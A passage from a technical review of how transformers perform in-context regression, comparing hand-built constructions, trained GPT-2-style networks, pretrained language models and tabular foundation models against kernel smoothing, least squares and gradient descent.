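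The gain depends on how smooth the functions are. Let $\alpha$ measure smoothness, so that $\alpha=1$ means Lipschitz and larger values mean that more derivatives exist and change gradually. No method can guarantee an expected squared error that shrinks faster than

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

over all functions with smoothness $\alpha$, a limit that statisticians call the minimax rate. In five dimensions, a hundred times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of about 3.7 if $\alpha=1$ and about 12 if $\alpha=3$. At $\alpha=1$ the exponent is $2/(d+2)$, the same power of $n$ as in the guarantee of Collins and colleagues for a single softmax head on ReLU tasks. The extra machinery pays off when $\alpha$ exceeds one.

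The transformer of Ching and colleagues first computes each example's position relative to the query, along with its kernel weight. They chose the kernel so that the square root of the weight is piecewise linear, which lets ReLU units compute it exactly. A number of blocks proportional to $\log n$ then computes powers and products of the coordinates, and a similar number performs gradient descent on the weighted least-squares problem. The MLPs compute the kernel weights, rather than the attention layers, which sum the gradient over the examples.

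Depth stays logarithmic here because the problem has few unknowns. A cubic in three variables has 20 coefficients regardless of prompt length. With high probability, the window contains enough well-spread examples to keep the eigenvalues of the least-squares problem between two fixed positive numbers, so each gradient step reduces the error by a constant factor. Kernel ridge regression, by contrast, has $n$ unknowns, and its smallest eigenvalues shrink as examples get closer together.

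The proof uses linear attention. Ching and colleagues note that two ReLU heads can replace a linear head exactly, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. For softmax, they approximate each linear layer with two softmax layers followed by order $\log n$ feed-forward layers, which raises the total depth to order $\log^2n$. A softmax transformer can therefore match the optimal rate by imitating linear attention rather than using the softmax weights as a kernel.

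Earlier constructions also reached optimal or nearly optimal rates, but with networks that grow much faster. Ching and colleagues calculate that the kernel smoother in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025), by Shen and colleagues, needs a number of parameters proportional to $n$, while their own local polynomial construction needs a number proportional to $\log n$. Smaller networks also require less training data. For $\alpha=1$ and $d=3$, the theorems require a number of training prompts that grows like $n^{1.8}$ for the smoother and $n^{0.4}$ for the local polynomial, ignoring logarithms.

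### Unknown smoothness

Building the local polynomial construction requires knowing $\alpha$ in advance. The polynomial's degree is $\alpha$ rounded up, and the window has width $n^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}$. In three dimensions with 1,000 examples and all constants set to one, the window for $\alpha=3$ has width 0.46 and contains about 100 examples, while the window for $\alpha=1$ has width 0.25 and contains about 16. The builder fixes the degree and width before any prompt arrives, just as pretraining fixes the window of a single head.

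Guessing $\alpha$ too high or too low slows convergence. If the builder assumes $\alpha=3$ and the function is only Lipschitz, the window is too wide, and the standard bound on the squared error falls like $n^{-0.22}$ instead of $n^{-0.40}$. If the builder assumes $\alpha=1$ and the true value is 3, the window is too narrow, and the error from noise falls like $n^{-0.40}$ instead of the achievable $n^{-0.67}$.

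The architecture doesn't require the window to be fixed in advance. A deep network could choose it by cross-validation, as statisticians usually do. It would compute fits with several windows in parallel, measure how well each predicts labels left out of the fit, and favour the best one. Ching and colleagues don't build such a procedure. For adaptivity they cite *Optimal In-Context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025), by Ma, Wang and Samworth.

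### From existence to training

All these constructions choose the weights by hand. They show that gradient-based computation is possible with softmax, but like the early constructions for linear attention, they don't show that training finds those weights. Several algorithms usually lead to the same predictor, and a network could use any of them, or one that nobody has described.

If the layers are not allowed to change the inputs, Cheng and colleagues prove that a version of their construction is a stationary point of the training loss, including for softmax attention. Without that restriction, they find stationary points that alternate functional gradient steps with transformations of the inputs. Their trained networks consistently ended up close to these points. A stationary point can still be a poor predictor, like the softmax head with $\omega=\mu=0$.

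Ching and colleagues prove that any transformer in their class whose training loss is close enough to the minimum predicts at the optimal rate, given enough training prompts. The proof guarantees accuracy but doesn't identify the algorithm the transformer uses. They use the hand-built local polynomial in the proof only to show that a low loss is possible.

In the simulation, a trained 12-layer linear-attention transformer had lower error on prompts of 15 to 35 examples than a local cubic fit whose window was chosen by cross-validation. The transformer had an advantage because it had trained on functions from the same distribution, while the cubic fit had to estimate up to 20 coefficients from as few as 15 examples. The result is also weak evidence that the transformer was fitting polynomials, since a network that did only that would have no obvious reason to have lower error than the cubic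 fit.

Even when training finds a constructed solution, it may later lose it. Dragutinović and colleagues added an MLP to their softmax layer and trained it on prompts that reused a limited number of sets of class vectors, which let the network memorize the classes instead of inferring them from the examples. With two sets, the network memorized them from the start, and with 512 or more it kept learning from the prompt. With 16 sets, its accuracy on new classes rose and then slowly declined. The attention weights resembled the kernel gradient step, with some noise, when accuracy peaked, but no longer did by the end of training.

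## How full transformers trained on regression behave

To find out what a transformer learns, researchers usually train a full one, with many softmax attention layers, heads and MLPs, and compare its predictions with those of known methods.

### Matching least squares

The network in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* uses the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and eight softmax heads per layer. It receives inputs and labels as alternating tokens. Garg and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps on noiseless linear tasks in 20 dimensions, with 64 new prompts per step.

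Error here is a share of the label variance, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Least squares recovers the function exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. The two simpler baselines, nearest neighbours and the average of the products $y_ix_i$, did far worse.

The network does not seem to work by memorizing weight vectors during training and picking the one that best fits the prompt. Even the closest of its 32 million training vectors would give an error of about 0.2. In another run, Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 different vectors, the closest of which would give an error of about 0.5, yet the network predicted new functions about as well as before.

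The same architecture learned other methods when the training tasks changed. On linear functions with only three nonzero weights out of 20, it nearly matched Lasso, a regression method that favours sparse solutions. On random decision trees with 100 examples, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-fitting program. These trees depend only on the signs of the inputs. Giving XGBoost the signs directly reduced its error to 0.31, still far above the transformer's. Garg and colleagues knew of no algorithm whose predictions matched the network's on these trees.

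### Why one smoothing head is not enough

Nearest neighbours isn't hard to beat on linear tasks in 20 dimensions. The nearest of 40 Gaussian inputs is typically about as far from the query as the query is from the origin, so copying its label is about as bad as predicting zero. Another test by Garg and colleagues gives stronger evidence against a single smoothing head. They fixed the sign of each input coordinate across all the examples in a prompt, which put the examples in one orthant (the 20-dimensional version of a quadrant). The query could have other signs.

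No single softmax head of the kind analysed so far can do well on these prompts. On a linear task its prediction is $w\cdot v$, where

$$v=\mu\sum_i a_i x_i .$$

The attention weights are positive, so $v$ lies in the same orthant as the examples, or in the opposite one if $\mu$ is negative. On average, half of the query's coordinates differ in sign from the matching coordinates of $v$. These coordinates alone contribute an error of 0.5, regardless of the scales or the prompt length. The same bound applies to any average of neighbours' labels.

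The transformer's error on these prompts was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, about three and seven times its error on ordinary prompts. Garg and colleagues' claim that the mismatch does not affect the model is therefore too strong. But 0.004 is still far below 0.5, so the network as a whole can't be a kernel smoother with positive weights.

Two opposite heads are not subject to this bound because they can give an example negative weight, but they still take only about one gradient step. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the earlier formulas give an error of about 0.58 for the best single head on ordinary prompts and 0.33 for the best layer with any number of heads. The transformer's error of 0.0006 is more than 500 times lower than the best layer's. Its later layers must therefore account for much of the reduction in error, using what earlier layers computed. Each head could still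 be a smoother, as in the opposite pairs and the kernel constructions.

### Whether twelve layers could run gradient descent

Gradient descent could roughly account for this accuracy. Suppose each layer takes one step, with its own fixed step size. In the limit of large $n$ and $d$ with $n=2d$, the distribution of the curvatures of the loss is known, and the smallest error that $t$ such steps can reach works out to

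$$\frac{1}{2^{t+1}-1}.$$

This is 1/3 for one step and 0.0005 for ten. With only 20 dimensions, the curvatures vary from prompt to prompt, so fixed step sizes would do somewhat worse. A 12-layer network would have few layers to spare, but its accuracy alone doesn't rule out plain gradient descent.

The tests on unusual prompts give mixed evidence. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the transformer matched least squares with up to ten examples, but its error stopped falling after that. A fixed number of gradient descent steps would behave like this, because they make slow progress in directions where the inputs vary little.

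Rescaling the inputs, however, gives evidence against gradient descent. Multiplying every input by 3 multiplies the curvature of the loss by 9, so gradient steps of the original size would diverge. The transformer's error with 40 examples rose to 0.58, which is poor but far from divergence. GPT-2 applies layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector, before every attention layer, and this may have limited the increase in error. Rescaling would not affect least squares, so the network does not implement that exactly either.

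GPT-2's causal mask also prevents it from running the multi-step construction for linear attention as written. In that construction, each example's token stores the error that remains after a step on all the examples. The mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first example's token never receives information about the others and cannot store that error. A causal transformer could instead run a version in which each token uses only the examples before it, or it could collect the data at the query's token and solve the problem there.

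### Agreement with the best predictor

Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers with textbook methods more systematically, using two measures. The first is the average squared difference between two methods' predictions on the same prompts. The second compares the textbook method's weight vector with the one that best fits the network's predictions at many queries for the same prompt.

A search over sizes led to a network with 16 layers and four heads per layer. On noiseless linear tasks in eight dimensions, least squares matched the network closely by both measures. Ridge regression, one step of gradient descent and one pass of stochastic gradient descent matched it much less closely. The best match changed with depth and label noise. With enough depth and width, the networks approached the Bayes-optimal predictor.

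How much this reveals about the algorithm depends on which predictor the network matches. Let $m$ be the Bayes-optimal prediction and $g$ the prediction of any other method that sees the same prompt. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-f(q))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(g-m)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(m-f(q))^2\big].$$

A network's squared distance from the optimal predictor therefore equals its excess error. If training succeeds, the network's predictions must match the optimal predictor's on prompts like those in training, regardless of how it computes them.

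On these noiseless tasks, least squares is optimal even when the prompt has fewer than $d$ examples and many functions fit them perfectly. In that case, least squares means the fit with the smallest weights, which gradient descent from zero also reaches. The network's close match with least squares therefore follows from its low error, and the same is true of a match with ridge regression on noisy tasks. The second measure adds little here because, for Gaussian queries, the two measures are equal whenever both predictors are linear in the query.

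Two other kinds of comparison are more informative. The first uses a network too small to reach the optimum. Many predictors have the same excess error as such a network, so the error alone doesn't imply that the network's predictions will closely match those of a particular predictor, such as a single gradient step.

The second is a prompt unlike those in training, on which the network was never trained to be optimal. Garg and colleagues gave noisy labels to a network trained on noiseless ones. Its error peaked when the number of examples was close to 20, the number of dimensions, and fell again with more examples. Least squares has the same peak because at that point it fits the noise exactly, using inputs that barely determine the function. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. The network therefore resembles least squares in a weakness that training did not reward, as well as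 in good performance.

By contrast, placing the query exactly on one of the examples doesn't distinguish least squares from a narrow attention window, because both would return that example's label. The transformer's error in this test was about 0.001 or less.

Akyürek and colleagues also decoded the weight vector, and sums of products of the inputs and labels, from the activations of late layers. Methods for linear regression use these quantities, so decoding them provides a kind of evidence about the network's algorithm that outputs can't, though Akyürek and colleagues call it preliminary. The encoding was nonlinear, so the decoder may have done some of the computation itself.

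### Softmax in small trained networks

Von Oswald and colleagues tested the components of a standard transformer separately. A single softmax head didn't match one gradient step on the tasks where their linear-attention head had, and adjusting the learning rate and starting weights didn't help. Two softmax heads came considerably closer but still didn't match it.

For each of the two trained heads, von Oswald and colleagues multiplied the key-query matrix by the head's value scale. The off-diagonal entries were almost equal and opposite in the two heads, so they cancelled in the sum, leaving the diagonal that a gradient step requires. This was an early sign of the opposite pairs that He and colleagues later studied in detail.

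Part of the remaining gap comes from the softmax. An ideal opposite pair takes a gradient step on centred inputs, and centring loses some information when prompts are short. For 10 Gaussian examples in 10 dimensions, the best centred step has an error of 0.55, compared with 0.52 for the best ordinary step. Training also ran for only about 10,000 steps, so the scales may not have reached their best values.

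Layer normalization caused similar problems. Even with linear attention, a single layer with layer normalization had a higher error than one gradient step, and extra heads didn't help much. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that normalizing each token discards information about the size of the inputs and labels. They also speculate that such losses become negligible in deep, wide transformers, but these experiments can't show that, because their 12-layer network with MLPs used linear attention and no layer normalization. That network closely resembled an accelerated form of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to even out the curvature.

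Softmax also seems to help the network combine each input with its label. The gradient-step construction needs both in the same token, while the GPT-2-style experiments put them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens and found that it matched one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before its error dropped, the first layer's output for each token began to depend strongly on the next token. They interpret this as copying each label into the same token as its input, so that the second layer can take the step. They couldn't train the network with linear attention in both layers and had to use softmax in the first.

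A deep softmax transformer may therefore use some heads to move information and others to do regression. A head that attends to the neighbouring token has a very narrow attention window, but the window's width is unrelated to the task's smoothness.

### Approaching kernel ridge regression layer by layer

An attention window that narrows around the query is of little use on linear tasks with Gaussian inputs. Yan and colleagues trained transformers on smooth nonlinear functions, where nearby examples are more informative than distant ones. They drew each function from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. The inputs had five dimensions, the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and each prompt had up to 40 examples.

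The networks were again GPT-2-style transformers, with 12 layers and eight softmax heads per layer, trained for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step. Yan and colleagues trained one network for each of three input distributions: uniform on a cube, Gaussian, and uniform on the unit sphere. They tested each network on five sets of 256 new prompts.

For these tasks, the Bayes-optimal predictor is kernel ridge regression with the same kernel and a penalty equal to the noise variance, $\lambda=0.0025$. To see how the network arrives at this predictor, Yan and colleagues estimated the network's prediction at each layer by freezing the network and training a separate linear readout, called a probe, to predict the label from that layer's activations at the query.

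The error fell with depth, most steeply in the first few layers. It came close to the error of kernel ridge regression after relatively few layers on short prompts and after more layers on longer ones. By the last layers, the network was close to kernel ridge regression at every prompt length shown.

Yan and colleagues also compared the coefficients $w_i$ of kernel ridge regression with coefficients fitted to the network's predictions. To get the latter, they collected a layer's predictions at 200 queries for the same prompt and fitted them with the sum $\sum_i w_i\,k(x_i,q)$. The cosine similarity between the two sets of coefficients increased with depth for all three input distributions.

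This is a stricter test than comparing errors. Rearranging the equation for the coefficients gives

$$w_i=\frac{y_i-\hat f(x_i)}{\lambda},$$

where $\hat f$ is the fitted function. Each coefficient is the fit's remaining error on one example, multiplied by 400 in this setting. Two functions can have almost equal predictions and still have quite different coefficients. But the recovered coefficients describe only the function that a layer's predictions trace out. They are not attention weights, and the network need not store them anywhere.

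Two checks showed that the probes did not create the trend. First, Yan and colleagues repeated the measurements on a network with random weights. The similarity stayed near zero and the error hardly changed from layer to layer, whether they reused the old probes or trained new ones. Second, they replaced the probes with the trained network's own final readout. The predictions were noisier in the middle layers but agreed closely with the probes in the last ones.

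The trend still has a more general explanation than an iterative solver. Each probe is trained to predict the label as accurately as possible, and later layers have had more opportunity to combine the examples. By the same identity as before, a layer's predictions must approach those of kernel ridge regression as its error approaches the minimum. An iterative solver would produce this gradual approach, but so would many other computations spread over 12 layers.

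The effect of prompt length is ambiguous too. Yan and colleagues note that it agrees qualitatively with their theory, in which longer prompts require more depth when $\lambda$ is fixed. But longer prompts also have a lower minimum error, so a network using any method must compute more accurately to get close to that minimum.

### The wrong kernel and the wrong noise level

To check that the match was specific to the Gaussian kernel, Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the arc-cosine kernel on inputs from the sphere. The similarity of the network's coefficients to the arc-cosine version's rose in the early layers and then declined, while their similarity to the Gaussian version's kept rising. The network's error was also close to the Gaussian version's and clearly different from the arc-cosine version's.

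This rules out the possibility that the network would resemble kernel ridge regression no matter which kernel was used. But the labels came from a Gaussian-kernel process, so every near-optimal predictor has to pass this test, and passing it doesn't show that the attention layers compute a Gaussian kernel.

Changing the noise in the test prompts was more informative because it tested the network outside its training conditions. Yan and colleagues compared the network with kernel ridge regression, keeping the penalty suited to the training noise. The ratio of the two methods' errors generally moved closer to one in the later layers. It stayed above one when the test labels had little noise and fell below one when they had a lot.

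They suggest that the network behaves like a solver that stops early. Stopping early leaves the fitted function closer to zero than the exact solution, as a larger penalty would. Take a direction in which the kernel matrix has an eigenvalue equal to $\lambda$. The exact solution multiplies the labels' component in that direction by 0.5. If a solver stops when the factor has reached only 0.4, the ratio of its squared error to that of the exact solution is:

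| Noise level in the test prompt | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|
| None | 1.44 |
| Same as in training (0.05) | 1.04 |
| Twice that in training (0.10) | 0.80 |

The pattern agrees with the measurements, but any other source of extra shrinkage would also produce it. The result also suggests that the network keeps the penalty it learned in training instead of estimating the noise from the prompt. This resembles a single softmax head, whose window suits the noise level of its training tasks. The noise level never varied in training, so learning to estimate it would not have improved the network's predictions there.

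### Five solvers and one answer

To find out which solver the network resembles, Yan and colleagues then ran five iterative methods on the same prompts: Richardson iteration with and without division by the row sums, conjugate gradients, gradient descent, and Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent. For each layer and each method, they looked for the iteration whose coefficients were most similar to the layer's.

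Deeper layers generally matched later iterations of all five solvers. In the last layers, the best similarities were nearly the same for every solver. All five converge to the same solution, so a network close to that solution is also close to the late iterations of each. Which iteration best matched a layer mostly reflected how fast the solver converges. Since the two versions of Richardson iteration converge about equally fast, the comparison couldn't test whether the softmax's division by the row sums has the same role in the trained network as in the construction. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish which solver, if any, the network runs.

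Given their architecture, the trained networks are unlikely to be running the paper's own construction. With its preparation and readout steps, the construction could fit only three iterations into 12 layers. It also requires every example's token to attend to all the other examples, which the trained networks' causal mask prevented. A trained network could use its eight heads and its MLPs more efficiently, but it would then be running a different algorithm.

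### Evidence beyond matching outputs

Comparing a transformer's outputs with an algorithm's can rule out that algorithm. Such comparisons exclude a single smoothing head for the linear tasks of Garg and colleagues, and kernel ridge regression with the arc-cosine kernel for the tasks of Yan and colleagues. They can't distinguish between methods that give the same answers, and many methods do near the optimum.

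Von Oswald and colleagues recognized this problem and ran two more tests on their single linear-attention layer. They rescaled its trained weights, averaged them with the weights of the gradient-descent construction, and found that the averaged layer had the same error. They also applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for only one application. After they reduced its step size by a quarter, its error fell over 50 applications just as gradient descent's did. A layer that implemented an unrelated algorithm would be unlikely to pass both tests.

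The first test became harder with depth, even for linear attention. In a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer, averaging the trained weights with the construction's raised the error, although the outputs still matched closely. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute the higher error to rescalings that affect each other across layers, which their simple correction didn't handle. The weights of a full softmax transformer are even harder to compare with a construction because the model also has MLPs, layer normalization and heads that copy tokens.

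Yan and colleagues did not measure attention windows at any layer and used the same kernel bandwidth for all tasks, so their experiments can't show whether the heads of a deep softmax transformer narrow their windows when the training functions are less smooth, as a single head does. Training separate networks on tasks with different bandwidths and comparing their attention weights would test this.

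Mixing several bandwidths in one training set would show whether a deep network can also adapt to the prompt. The optimal predictor for such a mixture makes one kernel ridge prediction per bandwidth and weights each by how probable that bandwidth is, given the examples. A network with a fixed window in every layer could still approximate this predictor if different heads had windows of different widths and later layers chose between them. An experimenter would have to examine the heads as well as the predictions to detect this.

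## Signs of kernel smoothing in pretrained language and tabular models

Theorists built or trained most of the transformers discussed so far for the tasks they wanted to study. Language models learn to predict the next word of ordinary text, but they also pick up tasks from examples in a prompt. Tabular foundation models are closer to the setting that theorists study. Their developers train them on many synthetic prediction tasks, and users then give them a real table with some labeled rows and others to predict. Both kinds of model use softmax attention, so kernel smoothing could occur in either.

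### A kernel argument that leads to linear attention

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* that a language model given labelled examples should behave like a kernel smoother. They treat pretraining text as the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a word at each step. Each task has its own starting state. A prompt contains $n$ examples of one task, and the ideal predictor infers the task from these examples, then applies Bayes' rule to the query.

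In this model, a matrix summarizes how reading an input text $x$ changes the probabilities of the hidden states. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of its entries. The kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x'),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $\phi$ over pretraining text. According to the theorem, the kernel-weighted average of the labels differs from the Bayesian prediction by a term that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, plus a constant. The constant depends on how far the task's texts differ from pretraining text as a whole, so the two predictions need not agree exactly even with unlimited examples.

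The proof starts from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[k(q,x_i)\,\phi(x_i)\big]=\phi(q),$$

which holds if $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the task's inputs. If the probability of each label is linear in $\phi$, weighting the labels by $k$ gives the right answer at the query on average. The proof then shows that the Bayesian prediction approaches the same answer. The examples soon identify the task, because the probability of every other task falls exponentially with $n$.

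This result is actually about linear attention, because the kernel is a dot product with a fixed matrix in the middle and can take negative values. The theorem divides by the sum of the weights, but the proof divides by $n$, so the predictor in the proof is one step of preconditioned gradient descent on the features $\phi(x)$. Because of the identity, such a step recovers the slope from an infinitely long prompt. Han and colleagues call the match with softmax attention a loose analogy. The theorem supports the gradient-descent account at least as well as it supports an attention window. The printed proof also has a gap, because it treats the joint probability of an input and its label as the probability of the label given the input.

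### Measurements inside GPT-J

The experiments of Han and colleagues are separate from the theorem. They used GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers of 16 attention heads each, mainly on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Averaged over many prompts, much of the attention from the last token went to the end of the query and the first few tokens of the prompt. A visible share also went to the label of each example, which would be necessary for the model to predict by a vote among labels.

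To test whether that vote determines the output, they took each head's largest attention weight within each example, weighted the example's label by it, and chose the label with the highest total. Predictions from the best head, in layer 17, matched the model's answer on 89.2% of the inputs and the true label on 86.4%. Other accurate heads were in nearby layers.

If the head and the model made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on 72% or 79% of the inputs, depending on whether the model's accuracy is 80.5% or 89.6% (the paper gives both figures). The observed agreement is higher, so the head and the model make some of the same mistakes. But the researchers picked this head as the best of 448 after seeing the results. When they used one head for all six tasks, agreement ranged from 62% to 82%.

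The causal direction is also unclear. A head could attend to examples with a particular label because earlier layers had already computed that label as the answer, in which case the head's attention would match the answer without causing it. Removing the head and checking whether the answer changes would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

Another measurement makes this concern more serious. Han and colleagues gave the model each text on its own and compared its next-word predictions. Attention between the query and an example correlated with how similar these predictions were, most clearly in the heads that best reproduced the output, though they acknowledge that the correlation was not high. A kernel smoother with a learned similarity measure would produce this pattern, but so would a model that had already recognized the query as positive and then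 attended to other positive reviews.

They also trained linear probes on the heads' keys and values. Near each example's label, the keys contained information about what the model would predict from that example's text alone, and the values contained the label. A kernel smoother needs both, but so do many other algorithms that compare examples, including a gradient step.

The MNLI result looks wrong. GPT-J got 38.3% right on this three-way task about whether one sentence follows from another, while kernel regression on the features of GPT-J's best head got 97.4%. Even if the 97.4% is correct, a predictor that much more accurate than the model can't describe what the model computes.

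Two known behaviours of language models also don't fit the kernel regression account. Their answers depend on the order of the examples, which a kernel smoother ignores, and they often still answer well when the example labels are random, which should make a weighted vote over those labels fail. Han and colleagues list both as unexplained. The abstract of the journal version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025), no longer proposes that language models simulate kernel regression. It now offers kernel regression as a way of understanding their behaviour.

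### Nearest neighbours in GPT-2

GPT-2, an older and smaller model, provides stronger evidence about individual heads. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) froze its weights and trained only a new input layer and output layer. Each prompt had 100 labeled bit strings. The first 20 labels were random, and each later string had the same label as the nearest earlier string. GPT-2 predicted the later labels almost perfectly, and some of its heads attended to the label of the nearest earlier example. A frozen transformer with random weights did little better than chance after the same training.

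Pretraining on text had therefore given GPT-2 attention heads that can do this lookup. They resemble induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. But the trained input layer determined how the strings were represented. It could, for example, have encoded each bit as 1 or −1, which gives all the string vectors the same length and makes their dot product an exact measure of distance. The experiment shows that the frozen heads can implement nearest neighbours when the inputs suit them, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 does so with an ordinary text prompt.

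Bhattamishra and colleagues also gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B ordinary prompts of bits and labels. The labels came from conjunctions, which are true only if certain bits have the right values, or from majority votes among bits. With up to seven bits, all three models matched or beat a nearest-neighbour rule, and GPT-4 still slightly beat it with 15. Nearest neighbours isn't the best method for either kind of function, so its accuracy is a modest standard, and reaching it doesn't show which algorithm a model uses.

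### An adaptive width for estimating densities

The clearest sign of a window in a language model comes from a task without labels. In *Density estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) prompted LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral with up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn from a fixed distribution, and read off the probability the model gave to each possible next number. The models' estimates approached the true distribution as the list grew.

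Kernel density estimation is the standard smoothing method for this problem. It places a copy of a kernel $K$ at every observed number $X_i$ and averages the copies:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\Big(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\Big).$$

The width $h$ plays the same role as the attention window. In the textbook method, it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$, so it falls by about 45% as the number of observations $n$ grows from 10 to 200.

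For each list length $n$, Liu and colleagues searched for the width $h$ and shape $s$ of the kernel $e^{-|bx/h|^s}$ that best reproduced LLaMA-2's output. Here $b$ is a scaling constant that depends on $s$, and $s=2$ gives a Gaussian. The fits were close. Kernels of this form don't fit everything; for example, they could not match a histogram that starts with one imaginary observation in every bin. As $n$ grew, the fitted width shrank much faster than $n^{-1/5}$, while $s$ rose from about 0.1 to about 1.

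A single softmax head with fixed weights cannot narrow its window as the prompt grows. If the kernel description is right, other parts of the network must be adjusting the width. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the models contain "dispersive induction heads", which raise the probability of tokens seen before and of tokens similar to them.

The fit uses only the model's outputs and has two free parameters at every list length, so it can't show that such heads exist. The odd shape at short lengths suggests another explanation, that the model mixes exact copies of past numbers with a nearly flat initial guess. That mixture would look much like a kernel with $s=0.1$, which is a sharp spike with very long tails. As the list got longer, the flat part would fade and the fitted width would fall, without any head measuring the distance between numbers.

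### Regression with numbers in a prompt

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary regression. They drew functions of one to four variables from Gaussian processes, either very smooth (a Gaussian kernel) or very rough (a Matérn kernel, whose functions are continuous but have no slope anywhere). Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters received up to 49 noisy examples as text and predicted the next value. The researchers compared the models' errors with those of Gaussian-process regression, which is nearly the best possible method here, and with the expected error of copying the label of the nearest example.

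The models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression and were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. Models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families served as further comparisons. The gap from the nearest-neighbour rule is evidence against copying a single label, but possibly not strong evidence. The paper gives a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. With those values, copying a label has an expected squared error of at least 0.002, because both the copied label and the target contain noise. Always answering zero has an error of exactly 0.002, so a model could beat the nearest-neighbour rule without learning anything. The study also has no baseline that averages labels over a well-chosen window, so it can't distinguish a kernel smoother from kernel ridge regression.

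Akata and colleagues then tested what kind of function the models seem biased toward by computing how probable their predictions would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions of one variable, the roughest kernel fitted best. Most of this preference may be an artefact, because rough kernels give wider predictions and so penalise errors less. The same preference appeared when the researchers replaced the language model with a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. After a correction, some of the preference for rough kernels disappeared, but a preference for short length scales remained. For functions of three or four variables, the smoothest kernel fitted best.

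Fine-tuning had a clearer effect. After up to 10,000 steps of training on smooth functions, the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on new functions fell toward those of Gaussian-process regression, and its predictions became more probable under smooth kernels. With supervised training, its predictions for rough functions tended to become less probable under the kernels tested. These shifts are consistent with what Collins and colleagues proved about the smoothness of training tasks. But any learner that learns expectations from its training data would show the same pattern, and nobody measured the attention weights before and after fine-tuning.

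### Why tabular models need to attend locally

Tabular foundation models remove one large obstacle because they are trained directly on in-context prediction. TabPFN, the first widely used one, was trained on synthetic datasets with up to about 1,000 rows. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) asked why such a model keeps improving when a user gives it more rows than any of its training datasets contained.

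Nagler treats variance and bias separately. Softmax attention is spread over the rows, so with fixed model weights, the influence of any single row shrinks as the table grows. He proves that the variance of a one-layer softmax transformer then falls like $1/n$, whatever its weights are.

The bias is harder to remove. Suppose two functions agree near the query and differ everywhere else. A predictor that is right about both in the limit must give the same answer for both, so it must ignore the labels far from the query. Nagler makes this precise for predictors that depend little on any single row. If the bias vanishes for a rich enough class of functions, redrawing the labels outside a shrinking neighbourhood of the query does not change the prediction in the limit. The result does not constrain linear regression, because two linear functions that agree near the query agree everywhere.

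A softmax layer with fixed weights doesn't become local in this sense. As the table grows, each head's output approaches the limit that Boursier and Boyer used, in which distant rows keep a fixed share of the weight. Adding heads can make the remaining bias small, but there is no reason to expect it to vanish.

The argument also applies to deeper networks, because layer normalization bounds the length of the vectors entering each attention layer, which in turn bounds the scores. A head whose scores lie between −5 and 5 can give one row at most about 22,000 times the weight of another. In a table with many millions of rows, the distant rows can together outweigh the nearest few at every layer.

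Nagler tested the prediction on TabPFN with 500 simulated datasets, in which the probability of a label varied as a sine wave with the sum of five Gaussian features. The variance fell like $1/n$. The bias fell until about 1,000 rows, near the limit of the training sizes, and then levelled off. He then gave the model only the rows nearest each query. The number of rows he kept grew like $n^{4/9}$, so the model saw 60 rows out of 10,000. The bias kept falling, and the variance rose slightly.

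This result comes from one function and the first version of TabPFN. Later models handle far larger tables, up to 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5 and 500,000 for TabICL. Training on larger tables can move the point where the bias stops falling, but by the argument above, it can't remove that point while the scores stay bounded.

### Replacing the last layer with a kernel smoother

TabICL normally ends in an MLP that turns the embedding of a test row into a prediction. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced that MLP with an explicit kernel smoother that compares the rows' embeddings, and called the result KernelICL. They fine-tuned the network on synthetic datasets and tested it on 55 real two-class datasets.

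The last column of the table measures how widely the weights spread. It equals $m/n$ if $m$ of the $n$ training rows share all the weight equally.

| Last layer | Mean accuracy | Share of rows in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 83.05% | – |
| MLP with the same fine-tuning | 82.91% | – |
| Softmax of dot products | 82.88% | 28.8% |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, number chosen per dataset | 82.79% | 11.9% |
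| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The softmax and Gaussian smoothers were at most 0.04 percentage points less accurate than the MLP that had the same fine-tuning, which is the fairest comparison. With equally concentrated weights, nearest neighbours were about five percentage points more accurate in the learned embeddings than on the raw features.

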